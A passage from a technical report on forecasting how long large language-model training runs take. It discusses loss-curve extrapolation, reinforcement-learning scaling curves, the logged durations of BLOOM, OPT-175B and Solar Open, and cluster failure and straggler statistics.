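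Bergsma and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters, provided that three things stayed fixed across sizes: the number of tokens per parameter, the shape of the learning-rate schedule, and the share of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates. Meta's Llama 2 models didn't meet these conditions, and their loss curves did not line up. A team that wants to use the method therefore has to plan for it before training the small models.

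During a run the final loss is still unknown, so the Cerebras researchers estimated it by choosing the value that best aligned the stretch between 25% and 50% of the run with a smaller model's curve. For the faulty 1.8-billion-parameter run, a comparison with a 500-million-parameter model showed that the trouble began near 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of machines. From that timing, the engineers knew not to spend time on the data used late in the run. They traced the fault to a numerical error in the loss computation that occurred only when the software split batches into pieces of certain sizes. After they fixed it and restarted from before the 60% mark, the loss followed the smaller model's curve closely.

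The researchers also tested how early they could pick the best of several settings. By predicting the final loss for each setting, they made a nearly perfect choice after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter one. Picking the setting with the lowest loss so far failed for the smaller model. But ranking several runs is easier than predicting the final loss of one, because an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change their order. For single runs, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* concludes that the final loss can generally be estimated from about a third of the way through training.

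The newest version needs no data from the large run at all. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, take the shape of the curve from small runs and combine it with a forecast of the final loss:

$$L(x) = (1 - \Phi(x))\,L_{\text{offset}} + \Phi(x)\,(L_* + \alpha\,C^{\beta})$$

$\Phi$ is the shared curve, $C$ is the total compute for the run, and the constants come from the small runs. The fraction $x$ is measured from the end of a short initial period, which the method discards because the loss is irregular then. The researchers at Meta used models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to predict the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. The average error was 0.16%, compared with 1.06% for the rescaling used by Qiu's group and 0.71% for the one from Cerebras. A team with such a forecast can compare it with the actual loss every day of the run and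 investigate as soon as the two diverge.

### Forecasting the final loss before launch

Forecasting the final loss is the older part of this method. The forecast usually takes the form $L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is again a floor. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the practice famous by forecasting both the loss and the share of test problems solved for a leading commercial model. A successful forecast published after the run is weak evidence, though, because readers can't tell how many curves the forecasters tried.

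Some open projects now publish a forecast of the final loss before the run. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in the Delphi series, also reports on the largest run in that series, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast, fixed in advance, came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less computing than the run. Marin then tried a different kind of model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are used for any one token. Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team had predicted a loss of 2.252 and that the run finished with a lower one.

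Researchers in particle physics have had similar success with models trained on collision data instead of text. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to small runs and then trained five larger models. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

The accuracy of the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law fitted to models with up to 4 billion parameters predicted the losses of larger ones with an average error of 1.34%, and a more flexible curve reduced this to 0.79%. In another test, a power law without a floor underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50, which would make the forecast useless. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), the error from uncertainty about the exponent grows with the logarithm of how far the forecast extends beyond the trials. Forecasting at 100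 times the computing of the largest trial instead of 10 times doubles that part of the error.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey of the literature that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. Marin's results are compatible with this finding because they come from one team using one carefully controlled recipe. A forecaster who applies a published curve to someone else's model lacks that control and should expect a larger error.

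Forecasts of practical skills are less dependable than forecasts of loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to predict a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on mathematical problems from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful only when they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some skills level off or get worse as models grow, so no single formula fits them all. It instead uses a neural network trained on the records of many other runs. Given a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, the network predicted later accuracy with an average error of 1.99%. If a team plans to stop when the model reaches a certain test score, errors in predicting that score lead to errors in the estimated finish date.

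### Reinforcement learning

Pre-training at least has a planned number of tokens. Reinforcement learning can reuse the same problems for as long as the model keeps improving, so the team often has to decide when further gains are no longer worth the cost. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether the early part of such a run predicts the rest. They measured the pass rate, the share of the model's attempts at 1,000 reserved mathematics problems that were correct, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

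$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. For a larger model, the first 16,000 of 45,000 hours were enough to predict the rest. The fits left out the first 1,500 hours, when the pass rate rises in a different pattern.

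The prediction again depended heavily on the type of curve fitted. A power law fitted to the first half of the long run predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, but the actual rate levelled off near 65%. Leaving out more of the early data changed the power law's prediction to 74%. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5% in both cases.

Three repeated runs suggested an error margin of about two percentage points for the ceiling, which leaves a wide range of finishing dates for a team that wants a particular score. For example, suppose the target is 60% and the fitted values are those from the long run, a ceiling of 64.5% and $B = 1.70$. If nothing else changes, the run needs about 41% more computing to reach the target if the true ceiling is two points lower, and about 19% less if it is two points higher.

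Forecasts also worked only for stable recipes. The researchers' original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the model's answers had grown so long that the software cut off more than a tenth of them. Small batches looked better than large ones early on and then fell behind. A short trial can therefore favour the wrong settings, although a curve fitted to the early results may show which settings will level off at lower performance.

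*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a curve fitted to part of a run gives highly reliable predictions in mathematics for up to twice the compute used in that part, but that predictions in coding and planning are more variable. It also reports that most runs end long before the S-shaped curve levels off. In that range, it works about as well to assume that the score rises by the same amount each time the compute doubles. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports sustained improvement of this kind, and Reflection AI saw no plateau in Beam's four-week campaign. Under this rule, a run that gained five points between the second and fourth weeks would need another four weeks to gain the next five. The curve has no end point, so the finishing date depends on how much the team is willing to spend.

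### Predicting the time left directly

A few computer scientists have tried to build progress bars for training. *Improving the Accuracy of Progress Indication for Constructing Deep Learning Models* (Dong, Zhang and Luo, 2022) describes one for models that stop training once their error on reserved data no longer improves. The indicator has to predict when that will happen as well as how fast the machine is working. An earlier version updated its forecast only when the training software checked that error, and the checks were so far apart that the estimate often took a long time to become reasonably accurate. The newer version adds checks between the planned ones, so the indicator has more information early in the run.

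This approach suits runs with no fixed end point. For pre-training with a fixed number of tokens, predicting the stopping point is useful only if the team might change the plan.

### What the trials can miss

All of these methods assume that the large run will use the same recipe as the runs behind the forecast, and that the recipe will behave the same way. The second assumption failed when Marin trained a model with 32 billion parameters. Trials with 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly, with losses ahead of schedule, but the 32-billion run had repeated loss spikes even though its size lay between the two. Marin first tightened the limits on each update and had the software skip abnormal steps. When the spikes continued, the team changed the model's architecture mid-run, keeping the trained parameters and gradually raising the learning rate again. OpenAI also carried out trial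 runs before GPT-4.5, and its first estimate for the full run was still about two years.

The numerical error at Cerebras was another fault that no forecast could have included, because it depended on how the software divided the batches after a restart. Smaller runs helped the engineers find the error after it occurred, a more realistic use of such runs than ruling out errors in advance.

Loss curves plotted against training steps may not show hardware trouble. After a restart from a checkpoint, the loss continues much as before, however long the repair took, so a run can match its predicted loss almost perfectly and still finish weeks late.

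## Run logs: planned and actual durations of openly documented runs

A few teams have published logs of whole training runs, with the speed at each step and notes on what went wrong. Two runs from 2022 are useful to compare with their plans because the models were almost the same size and were trained on the same type of GPU. BLOOM finished within the time its team had announced, while OPT-175B took almost twice as long as its training speed implied.

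Teams mostly publish the speed of the training step alone. This excludes the time spent saving checkpoints, loading data and writing logs, so a duration calculated from it is a best case. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes training a 120-billion-parameter model on a single machine, calls this speed ordinary throughput.

### BLOOM's slow start

BigScience (2022), the collaboration that built BLOOM, announced during the run that training had started on 11 March and would last three to four months, "depending on throughput and unexpected events". The 176-billion-parameter model trained on 384 GPUs of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with another 32 in reserve.

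The engineers' working notes, BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*, include the formula they used for the ETA:

$$\text{days left} = \frac{105 \times \text{remaining tokens}}{2048 \times 2048 \times 86{,}400}$$

A full batch held 2,048 samples of 2,048 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens, and a step took about 105 seconds. In the notes' example, the run has processed 192.8 billion of 341 billion tokens, and the formula gives 42.95 days for the remaining 148.2 billion. The formula doesn't account for lost time. At the average pace of the run's first 109 days, the remaining tokens would have taken about 50 days.

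The formula also assumes a full batch. The team originally planned to start with 16 samples per batch and raise the number gradually to 2,048 over the first 20 billion tokens. Teams often start small because large batches add little early in training. The logged speed at 16 samples per batch was 1.051 samples per second, at which 341 billion tokens would take about 1,830 days, or five years. At the full batch size, the logged speed was 19.561 samples per second, which gives 98.5 days.

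Most of this difference comes from the way the software divided the work. It split the model into 12 stages on separate groups of GPUs, and each batch passed through the stages in small portions called micro-batches. If every stage needs one time slot per micro-batch, then $m$ micro-batches take $m + p - 1$ slots to pass through $p$ stages, so each stage is busy for this share of the time:

$$\text{busy share} = \frac{m}{m + p - 1}$$

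The run trained eight copies of the model side by side, with two samples per micro-batch. A batch of 16 therefore gave each copy a single micro-batch, and each stage was busy for one slot in 12, or 8% of the time. A full batch gave each copy 128 micro-batches and kept the stages busy 92% of the time. That explains an elevenfold difference in speed, but the difference in the log is nearly nineteenfold. The rest presumably comes from work that each step requires at any batch size, such as updating the parameters.

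The planned increase in batch size would have cut the ETA sharply even without any repair. The engineers expected the run to take several days to reach a batch of 384 samples, when each GPU would do around 90 trillion operations per second instead of 8 trillion. An ETA based on the speed at that point would have fallen from 1,830 days to about 160.

The team decided that this start was too slow and began with 192 samples per batch instead, one per micro-batch. Each GPU then ran at 73 trillion operations per second, about half of the 150 trillion it reached with a full batch. An estimate based on the first day's speed would have been about 200 days, still twice the time needed at full speed, but an outsider who knew the planned batch sizes could have corrected for this.

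### BLOOM's moving goal

The number of tokens was less certain than the speed. The settings in BigScience's notes specify 450 billion, the ETA formula uses 341 billion, and the finished model was trained on 366 billion. According to the notes, the run completed its first epoch, or one pass through the data, on 28 June. The log shows step 85,376 of 115,311, or 74% complete, which implies another 36 days. Measured against the formula's 341 billion tokens, the run was 95% complete and had less than five days left.

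It then continued past 341 billion because, according to the notes, "we still had the resources". At full speed the additional 25 billion tokens took about a week, and they brought some benefit. The training loss was 1.98 at the end of the first epoch, and BigScience's *Update training statistics* lists 1.939 for the final checkpoint, although a single step's loss is noisy. The team had also planned to keep lowering the learning rate until 410 billion tokens, so stopping at 341 billion would have skipped more of the small final updates.

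The model card from BigScience (2022), dated 6 July, gives step 95,000 as the current checkpoint. That is 117 days after the start, near the upper end of the announced range, but the exact duration is uncertain by several days. At 105 seconds per step, the 9,624 steps after the first epoch would have taken 11.7 days, but only eight days separate 28 June from 6 July. At least one of the dates must be wrong or refer to something else. According to the notes, the run moved from 48 machines to 24 on the evening of 4 July, after which each step would have taken roughly twice as long as 105 seconds.

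The announcement also looks more accurate than it would have if the team had kept to the settings. At BLOOM's average pace, 450 billion tokens would have taken about 144 days, nearly five months. The engineers' own best-case estimate for that amount was 120.8 days, but they seem to have transposed two digits and entered the model's size as 167 billion parameters. With 176 billion, the same calculation gives 127.3 days. (It uses eight operations per token for each parameter instead of the usual six, because the software repeated some computations to save memory.)

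### Why BLOOM lost so little time

At full speed, BLOOM would have trained on its 366 billion tokens in 106 days. The run took about 11 days longer, partly because of its slow start. Few large runs with public records have come this close to their full-speed time.

The team's four spare machines probably helped, because the run could not continue with fewer than 48. Jean Zay also limited each job to 100 hours, so the engineers set the software to save a checkpoint and exit ten minutes before the limit. They kept further jobs in the queue so that the next one would start automatically.

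*The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, from Hugging Face, which led the engineering, gives more credit to the number format. The team had spent several months training a 104-billion-parameter model in FP16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent numbers much above 65,000. The loss kept diverging, and the attempt failed completely. For BLOOM they used BF16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a far wider range at lower precision. One failure and one success can't isolate the format's effect, but OPT-175B offers some support, since it trained in FP16 and its loss diverged repeatedly.

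The records also show that BLOOM was lucky in some respects. The run saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or every 7.3 hours at full batch size, and each save took only about 40 seconds. By the Young/Daly formula, that interval is best only if failures occur about once in 100 days. The engineers noted that the run had lost several hours of work in a crash the night before, and suggested saving every four hours, which would suit one failure a month. Storage was a reason to save less often, because each full checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes and someone had to delete the old ones.

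A faulty GPU could have caused a longer delay, because after a crash the next job might start on the same machine and crash again, and the engineers had no way to tell which machine was faulty. An automatic check ran every hour and sent an email if the run was neither active nor in the queue, so a run that stopped at night could stay down until someone read the message.

### OPT-175B: a fast run with long interruptions

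Meta trained OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, on 992 GPUs. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report speeds of up to 147 trillion operations per second for each one. The engineer's reference page *OPT 175B* cites a total of 4.30 × 10²³ operations from Meta's final update on the project. The full-speed duration is therefore

$$\frac{4.30 \times 10^{23}}{992 \times 147 \times 10^{12} \times 86{,}400} \approx 34 \text{ days}$$

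Training began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022, or 63 days if both dates count. According to the same page, Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has given the duration as 56 days, but the page doesn't explain the difference. The shorter figure may exclude a first attempt. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team abandoned an initial full-scale run, numbered 11, after finding major problems, and started a new series of runs numbered 12. Neither source confirms that this accounts for the difference. The paper gives the duration only as two months.

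When a forecaster uses OPT-175B as a precedent, the result depends on which dates they count. The run achieved 54% of what it would have done at full speed without interruption if measured over 63 days, or 61% over 56 days. The course notes also refer to 33 days of training, which matches a calculation for 1,024 GPUs at full speed with no failures, so a reader could easily mistake an ideal duration for a real one.

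Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) reports that the chips ran roughly 17% faster than NVIDIA researchers had published for similar hardware. A planner using NVIDIA's figure would have estimated about 40 days, and the run would have finished more than two weeks late despite running faster than planned.

Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines, from which Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were also at least 70 automatic restarts. Manual and automatic restarts together averaged about one every 14 hours.

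Restarts alone probably don't explain the delay. If the run lasted 63 days, it took 29 days longer than it would have at full speed. That is more than six hours for each of the 105 restarts, which seems long for the automatic ones. The 147 trillion operations per second was also a maximum, so the average speed was presumably lower.

The loss divergences must have added to the delay too. When the loss shot up, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. FP16 training multiplies the loss by a scaling factor to keep small numbers from being rounded to zero, and this factor tended to collapse towards zero when the loss diverged. The team therefore looked for a checkpoint where the factor had not collapsed and after which the model's internal values would fall instead of growing without limit. They also tried a simpler optimiser during the run, but it soon stopped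 making progress and they switched back. Switching to a newer version of the training software partway through improved both stability and speed.

None of these sources breaks down the lost time into hardware problems, divergences and low speed. A forecaster can therefore learn the size of the delay from OPT-175B, but not how much a more stable model or better hardware would have reduced it.

Meta had given the team 1,024 GPUs for three months, nearly three times the ideal duration. The team needed much of that margin even before the main run. According to the course notes, a bug in the code that divided the model among GPUs ruined some early tuning runs. The team was under strong pressure to keep going, as its logbook put the cost of idle machines at $2,500 an hour, which comes to about $1.7 million over 29 days.

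### Solar Open: a deadline first, then the speed

Upstage planned Solar Open, its Korean and English model, in the opposite order. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the team had 480 GPUs and wanted to train on 20 trillion tokens within three months. It chose the model's size to fit those limits, aiming for about 100 billion parameters, with 10 billion used for each token. The final model used 12 billion, which increased the operations per token by a fifth.

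The team prepared 19.7 trillion tokens. Training on them in 90 days, with no time lost, required about 5,280 tokens per second from each GPU. The GPUs were NVIDIA B200s, then very new, and the first measured speed was 4,000 tokens per second. (The report doesn't specify whether its speeds are per GPU, but at 4,000 tokens per second for the whole cluster, training would take about 156 years.) At 4,000 tokens per second per GPU, the run would have taken 119 days even without failures and missed its deadline by a month.

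Part of the difficulty appeared only at full scale. On 16 machines, each GPU processed 5,500 tokens per second, which would have met the deadline with a few days to spare. On 60 machines, the speed fell to 4,267 tokens per second per GPU, so 3.75 times as many GPUs gave only 2.9 times the throughput. An estimate based on the smaller test would have been 25 days too short. The software had spread the model across all 480 GPUs, and the messages needed to combine their results grew with the number of machines. The engineers divided the machines into six groups of ten, each with its own copy of the model. This kept most communication within a group and raised the speed to 5,400.

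The other repairs were also software changes. The last column of the following table shows how long 19.7 trillion tokens would take at each speed with no interruptions.

| Change | Tokens per second per GPU | Days at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| First speed on the new GPUs | 4,000 | 119 |
| Skip data rearrangement that this set-up did not need | 4,800 | 99 |
| Divide the machines into six groups | 5,400 | 88 |
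| Return to a faster number format after one operation | 6,167 | 77 |
| Streamline one part of the attention computation | 6,200 | 77 |
| Update PyTorch, allowing compiled code and 8-bit arithmetic | 6,900 | 69 |
| Limit the tokens handled in one matrix operation | 7,200 | 66 |

Together, the changes cut the full-speed duration by 53 days. The third repair saved 11 days by fixing a small fault. One operation in the part of the model that selects which parameters to use needed high precision, so the code switched to a more precise but slower number format. It then failed to switch back, and later operations ran in the slower format too.

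Multiplying the report's percentage gains overstates the total speedup. The percentages compound to a doubling of speed, but the measured speed rose by 80%. For example, the 26.5% gain for dividing the machines into groups compares a speed of 5,400 with the 4,267 measured earlier on 60 machines, while the table shows a gain of only 12.5% for that step. A forecaster who multiplied the percentages would have predicted about 59 days instead of 66.

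The team also cut the time needed to start a run from more than eight hours to about eight minutes. At first, every process loaded the whole dataset before taking its share, and the processes blocked one another as they read from storage. The engineers changed the code so that each process read only the files it needed. With one failure every 56 hours, the rate in Lablup's records of this cluster, eight-hour restarts would have added more than nine days to a 66-day run.

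Lablup also describes a storage bottleneck that appeared when 60 machines read data together but not in tests on two to four. Engineers from several companies had to combine their monitoring data to find it. BLOOM's engineers had encountered a similar problem when a fault made the software hang under some conditions on 40 or more machines, while their routine test for new code used two.

At 7,200 tokens per second, the plan had about 24 days to spare for failures, slower training on long documents and other delays. It's harder to tell how much of that margin the run used, because its exact start and end dates aren't clear. Lablup collected its data during training between August and December 2025, which fits a three-month run but doesn't show when it began or ended. The speeds in the table have no dates, so they can't show how the team's ETA changed from week to week. Some of the repairs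 may have come before the main run started.

Many of these delays happened because the hardware was new. The engineers had to patch one software package by hand because it did not yet support the B200's software platform, and later releases of PyTorch have fixed several of the other problems. A team using the same chips a year later would start closer to the speed this run reached after its fixes, so the first month on new chips is a poor guide to later runs on them.

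The team could also have ended the run at a chosen level of performance instead of at the deadline. During training, they compared Solar Open with GLM-4.5-Base, a model of similar size trained on 23 trillion tokens. Solar Open matched it on English tests after about 10.7 trillion tokens and on Korean tests after 17.8 trillion, a difference of 24 days at the final training speed.

### When the repair comes

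Reflection AI relaunched Beam with only the last fifth of the steps left. The repairs shortened that stretch from about 4.2 days to 3.4, of which about 3.1 were actual training, including the slow return to full speed after restarts. If the team had made the repairs before launch, they would have saved over four days instead of less than one.

Solar Open's repairs could save up to 53 days because they could apply to the whole run. The time saved by a permanent speedup is proportional to the work remaining, so large falls in an ETA are most likely early on. But greater speed would not have prevented the K2 flagship's rollbacks or Marin's change of architecture partway through a run.

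The next table sets the four runs side by side. The full-speed times are calculations and leave out all interruptions.

| Run | Plan | Full-speed time | Actual time | Main surprise | Response and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 3–4 months | 106 days | About 117 days | Very low speed with small batches | Larger starting batch cut the first-day estimate from about 1,830 days to 200; extra tokens later added a week |
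| OPT-175B, 2021–22 | 3 months of GPU time, including tests | 34 days | 56 or 63 days | More than 100 restarts and repeated loss divergences | Replaced machines and rolled back; still 22–29 days over the full-speed time |
| Solar Open, 2025 | 3 months | 119 days before repairs, 66 after | Between August and December 2025 | Speed per GPU fell by 22% from 16 to 60 machines | Software changes cut the full-speed time by 53 days |
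| Beam, 2026 | No published date | 13.3 days | 21.9 days | Slow recovery of speed after restarts | Relaunch for the last fifth saved just under a day |

The three runs with known durations took between 1.1 and 1.9 times their full-speed time, so no single correction factor would have worked for all of them. Applying BLOOM's ratio to OPT-175B gives 38 days, at least 18 days too short, and applying OPT-175B's ratio to BLOOM gives between 174 and 196 days. Three runs are far too few to show how common either outcome is.

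### The runs without logs

Detailed public logs are rare. ML Engineering's *Publicly available training LLM/VLM logbooks* (2024) lists one project for 2021 and three for 2022, including BLOOM and OPT-175B. Meta released the OPT-175B logbook partly to show how much human work a large run needs when the machines or the training become unstable. Companies that regard their methods as commercial secrets have little reason to publish such logs.

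Finished runs are also over-represented, because a team that abandons a run seldom has a model to release or a technical report to write. BLOOM is listed in the table as having lost about 10% of its time, but the same collaboration had already spent months on the 104-billion-parameter model that failed, which is unusual in having public records. If that attempt counts as part of the project, the delay was several months. A multiplier taken from finished runs estimates only how long a run takes if the team completes it, which is narrower than what most forecasters want to know.

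Teams usually count a run's duration from the launch of the attempt that succeeded, after earlier trials have exposed many of the faults. Meta AI notes that this experimental work can use ten times as much computing as the final run. An outsider who learns that a company has begun training its next model may not know whether this is the final attempt or an earlier trial like OPT-175B's run 11.

It may be impossible to tell whether a repair worked, even from a complete log. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker recalls runs that crashed after about an hour several times, then continued for 12 to 24 hours on the same machines with the same code and data. The team had at first swapped machines after each crash, but later learned that it could sometimes just restart. If failures came independently every eight hours on average, the chance of two consecutive crashes within an hour each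 would be only about 1.4%, so engineers would have good reason to suspect a broken machine. If they had replaced one just before the long stretch began, the replacement would have looked like a successful repair in the log.

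## Cluster measurements: how failures and speed change during a run

Public run logs cover too few runs to show whether an early speed or failure rate usually persists, but companies that operate large clusters have measured far more. In their records, speed tends to rise during a long run because engineers keep improving the software, while failure rates rise and fall with no dependable pattern.

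### Restarts that make a run faster

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that detects failures and restarts jobs on the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Over three months, it recorded about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs. The most common kind, at 36.1%, was an error in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. Another 9.9% were hangs, in which a job stops making progress without an error message. In 17.3% of incidents, engineers had stopped the job on purpose to change its code or data.

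One job on 1,000 GPUs restarted 27 times in ten days. Its MFU rose over the same period because engineers used the restarts to install faster code, so the number of restarts alone would probably have been a misleading sign of trouble. After some restarts, the engineers deliberately went back several steps to check that the new code reproduced the old loss values exactly.

The researchers also followed two longer jobs, each on 9,600 GPUs. One ran for three months and trained a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The other ran for one month and trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Both teams started with a basic version of the training code and improved it as they went. MFU rose to 1.25 times its initial level in the dense run and 1.58 times in the mixture-of-experts run.

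A single jump of that size would cut the remaining time by 20% in the dense run and 37% in the mixture-of-experts run. The actual gains came in several jumps, so their effect on the whole run was smaller. As a rough calculation, if speed had risen evenly and operations per token had stayed the same, an ETA based on the first day's speed would have been 101 days for the 90-day dense run and 39 days for the 30-day mixture-of-experts run. Under the same assumptions, the naive ETA on day 15 of the mixture-of-experts run would have been 19 more days. An ETA based on that day's speed would have been 17 more days, still two days too long because it leaves out later improvements.

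Even a small speedup can justify a restart. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, restarting the whole job to change its code took 12.8 minutes, while ByteRobust's in-place method took 65 seconds. A 1% speedup saves about 1% of the remaining time, so a full restart is worthwhile if at least 22 hours of training remain, and an in-place change if about two hours remain. Engineers hold less urgent changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours, so training can speed up after a failure because of those changes rather than the repair.

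The dense run reached an ETTR of up to 97%, so removing every interruption would have shortened it by only about 3%. On a cluster this reliable, faster code is much more likely than fewer failures to move the ETA earlier.

### Slowdowns that incident records miss

Falls in MFU make up only 0.8% of the incidents in ByteRobust's records, but slow running is far more common. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 ByteDance pre-training jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They found that stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. In the worst cases, jobs wasted 45% of their computing time, so they took about 1.8 times as long as necessary.

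To measure this, the researchers used the recorded start and end times of each computation and data transfer in a sample of steps. They gave all operations of the same kind an equal duration, using the average for computations and the median for transfers. A simulator then replayed the job with these durations, preserving the dependencies between operations. The difference between the real and simulated times is the time lost to stragglers. By this definition, a healthy GPU is a straggler if the software gives it more work than the others.

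Uneven work was the usual cause. Some GPUs held a more demanding part of the model or received longer documents. Pauses while the software cleared unused memory caused further delays. Faulty machines were not a significant cause. Most steps in an affected job were slow by a similar amount, and larger jobs were not noticeably worse. This kind of slowdown can begin at the first step and last until someone changes the code. If it does, the early speed is a good guide to the later speed until then.

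Machines that deteriorate can slow a run that started well. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs suffered from such machines and finished 34.59% late on average. That delay would add about 35 days to a 100-day run. It is unclear why hardware mattered so much more in that study than at ByteDance. The ByteDance cluster that Lin and colleagues studied had generous network capacity, and the traces they could use covered only about half of the GPU-hours spent on language-model training.

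*MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, notes that damaged network parts can keep working at reduced speed for thousands of steps. At 20 seconds a step, 5,000 steps take more than a day. Lablup's operators had no record of how long each step took, so they noticed slow machines only when one session ran slower than another. They could have missed a machine that was slow in every session.

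### How often large runs fail

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3.1-405B is the usual reference point for failures. According to Lablup, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, and hardware caused most of them. That is an average of one interruption every 3.1 hours, or every 2.78 hours if planned stops are included.

Newer measurements from Meta suggest that larger runs need not lose much time to interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about one every 2.6 hours across the whole job. Even so, 95–97% of the time was effective.

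Dividing by the number of machines makes these rates comparable with those of other clusters. The rates in the table are based on an assumed eight GPUs per machine and on lengths of 90 and 30 days for ByteDance's three-month and one-month jobs. They exclude ByteDance's deliberate restarts.

| Run or cluster | GPUs in the run | Failures per 1,000 machines per day | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
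| Meta, larger research cluster | Various | 6.5 | Depends on job size |
| Meta, smaller research cluster | Various | 2.3 | Depends on job size |
| Meta, Llama 3.1-405B | 16,384 | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 hours |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 1.4 | 14 hours |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 2.6 | 8 hours |
| Lablup's cluster | 480 | 7.1 | 56 hours |

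The organisations count failures differently, so small differences in the table mean little. Lablup counts every session that ended abnormally, 23 in 1,294 hours of training, while Meta's research clusters count failures only in jobs with more than 128 GPUs and try to exclude users' own errors. The two ByteDance runs are easier to compare because the same system managed both. The researchers attribute the more frequent restarts and returns to earlier versions of the software in mixture-of-experts training to its greater need for custom code.

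The hypothetical 100-day run from the earlier calculations would take about 106 days at the lowest failure rate in the table and about 120 at the highest, so a fivefold difference in failure rate moves the finishing date by only about two weeks. A speed gain like that of ByteDance's mixture-of-experts run, at the same even pace of improvement, would shorten a 100-day run by more than three weeks.

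### Repairs that take far longer than average

Most failures are quick to deal with, but a few take hours. ByteRobust needed 93 seconds on average to get a job running again after locating a CUDA error. When the loss became "not a number", meaning a calculation had produced an invalid result, the average was 71 minutes and the longest was two hours. The cause can be bad data, a programming error or a GPU that occasionally calculates incorrectly, and engineers can't tell which from the symptom. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions of this kind came from seven machines, and finding each cause took between several hours and several days.

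In Lablup's records, recovery time depended on whether anyone was available to act. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when the software retried automatically and succeeded, compared with 3.3 hours for manual recovery. Manual recoveries took up to 53 hours, with the longest delays at night and on weekends. The difference between the medians is uncertain because there were only four successful automatic recoveries and 17 manual ones.

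Lablup also reports that automatic retries succeeded 2.7 times as often as manual starts, but this is misleading because it compares whole series of retries with single manual starts. A series counted as a success if any retry in it worked. Four of 12 series succeeded, against 13 of 104 manual starts (12.5%). The series included 61 retries, 30 of them in one series that kept failing after 25 hours of successful training. Without that series, four of 31 retries succeeded (13%), almost the same rate as for manual starts. The advantage of automatic retries was that the next attempt began after about 11 minutes, whereas people took anywhere from no time to more than seven hours.

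A few machines can also cause a large share of the problems. Lablup had 63 machines and needed 60 for the main run, so operators could leave out the ones they distrusted. Three machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions over 73 days, compared with about 5% expected if operators had chosen at random. But an exclusion shows only that operators were worried about a machine, and the machine with the most identified GPU failures (three of the ten) was not among those three.

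Meta has better evidence that removing such machines helps. Kokolis and colleagues searched for "lemon" machines, which repeatedly make jobs fail but pass the routine health checks. They used signals such as repair requests and past failures, and found 40 lemons across the two research clusters. After operators began removing them, the share of jobs with at least 512 GPUs that failed fell from 14% to 4%.

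Lemons made up 1.2% of the larger cluster, so a job on 128 randomly chosen machines would have a 79% chance of getting at least one. The invented run's 625 machines would include seven or eight on average. A large new cluster almost certainly has some, and its early failure rate can fall sharply once the operators find them. But identifying them takes a long record, because even a healthy machine occasionally has several failures close together.

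Small tests on Lablup's cluster had missed a storage bottleneck that arose when 60 machines sent many small, scattered read requests at once. The requests overwhelmed the service that tracks file locations, although the traffic to each machine looked normal. No failure rate or speed measured in the small tests would have led to a correct estimate of the start-up time.

### Clusters of about 100,000 chips

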